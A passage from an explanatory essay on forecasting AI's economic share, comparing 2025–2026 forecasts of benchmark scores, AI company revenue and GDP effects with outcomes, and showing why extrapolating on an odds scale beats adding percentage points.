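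He also notes that most of his quantities are hard to measure directly. He estimated AI's position in 2023 from the size of the AI market, which was put at $10 billion to $100 billion. Since automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of them. That inference becomes less reliable as AI gets cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $115 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026, which would imply about 0.2% by the same reasoning, while the Iceberg Index found that AI's skills overlapped with 11.7% of US wages. Overlap is a looser standard than automation, but a fiftyfold gap shows that revenue can be a poor guide to the share of work AI could do. To write a question that can be settled, a writer would have to replace "could readily automate" with an observable test, such as a fixed set of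 tasks, 2020 wages and a pass rate that independent experts judge.

### How recent forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

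| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
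| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects yet |

The forecasts were furthest off on capability, less so on use and revenue, and about right for the whole economy. They cover different periods and one unusually fast stretch of AI progress, so this pattern is only suggestive. It is still a reason not to infer a market share from a benchmark score, because capability far exceeded expectations without a similar surprise in employment or GDP.

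The revenue comparison probably mixes the two companies' accounting methods, so the $10 billion margin in July is less certain than it looks. Under either method, both companies were ahead of AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress that had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. OpenAI's lower figure was $50 billion, and Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have to nearly double their combined September revenue in three months to reach it by themselves.

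Todd attributes part of the error on capabilities to thinking in percentage points. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as going from 10% to 20%. But a share can't keep doubling, so odds are the better scale. Suppose AI's share of a market rises from 10% to 20% in a year:

| Method of extrapolation | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 points a year | 30% | 40% | 50% |
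| Multiply the odds by 2.25 a year | 36% | 56% | 74% |
| Double the share each year | 40% | 80% | 160% |

The odds method suits a count share while adoption is spreading. Revenue in dollars has no 100% ceiling, and extrapolating the exponential trend in OpenAI's revenue worked well through September 2026. Forecasting a value share requires more caution, because extending its past trend assumes r will keep changing as it has, and a platform can change r with one decision.

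Forecasters should also score s and r separately. Someone who expected AI to make 60% of novels at an r of 0.5 would have forecast a 43% value share. If AI instead made 80% of novels at an r of 0.19, the value share would still be 43%. The forecast would look correct despite underestimating AI's share of novels and greatly overestimating what each one earned.
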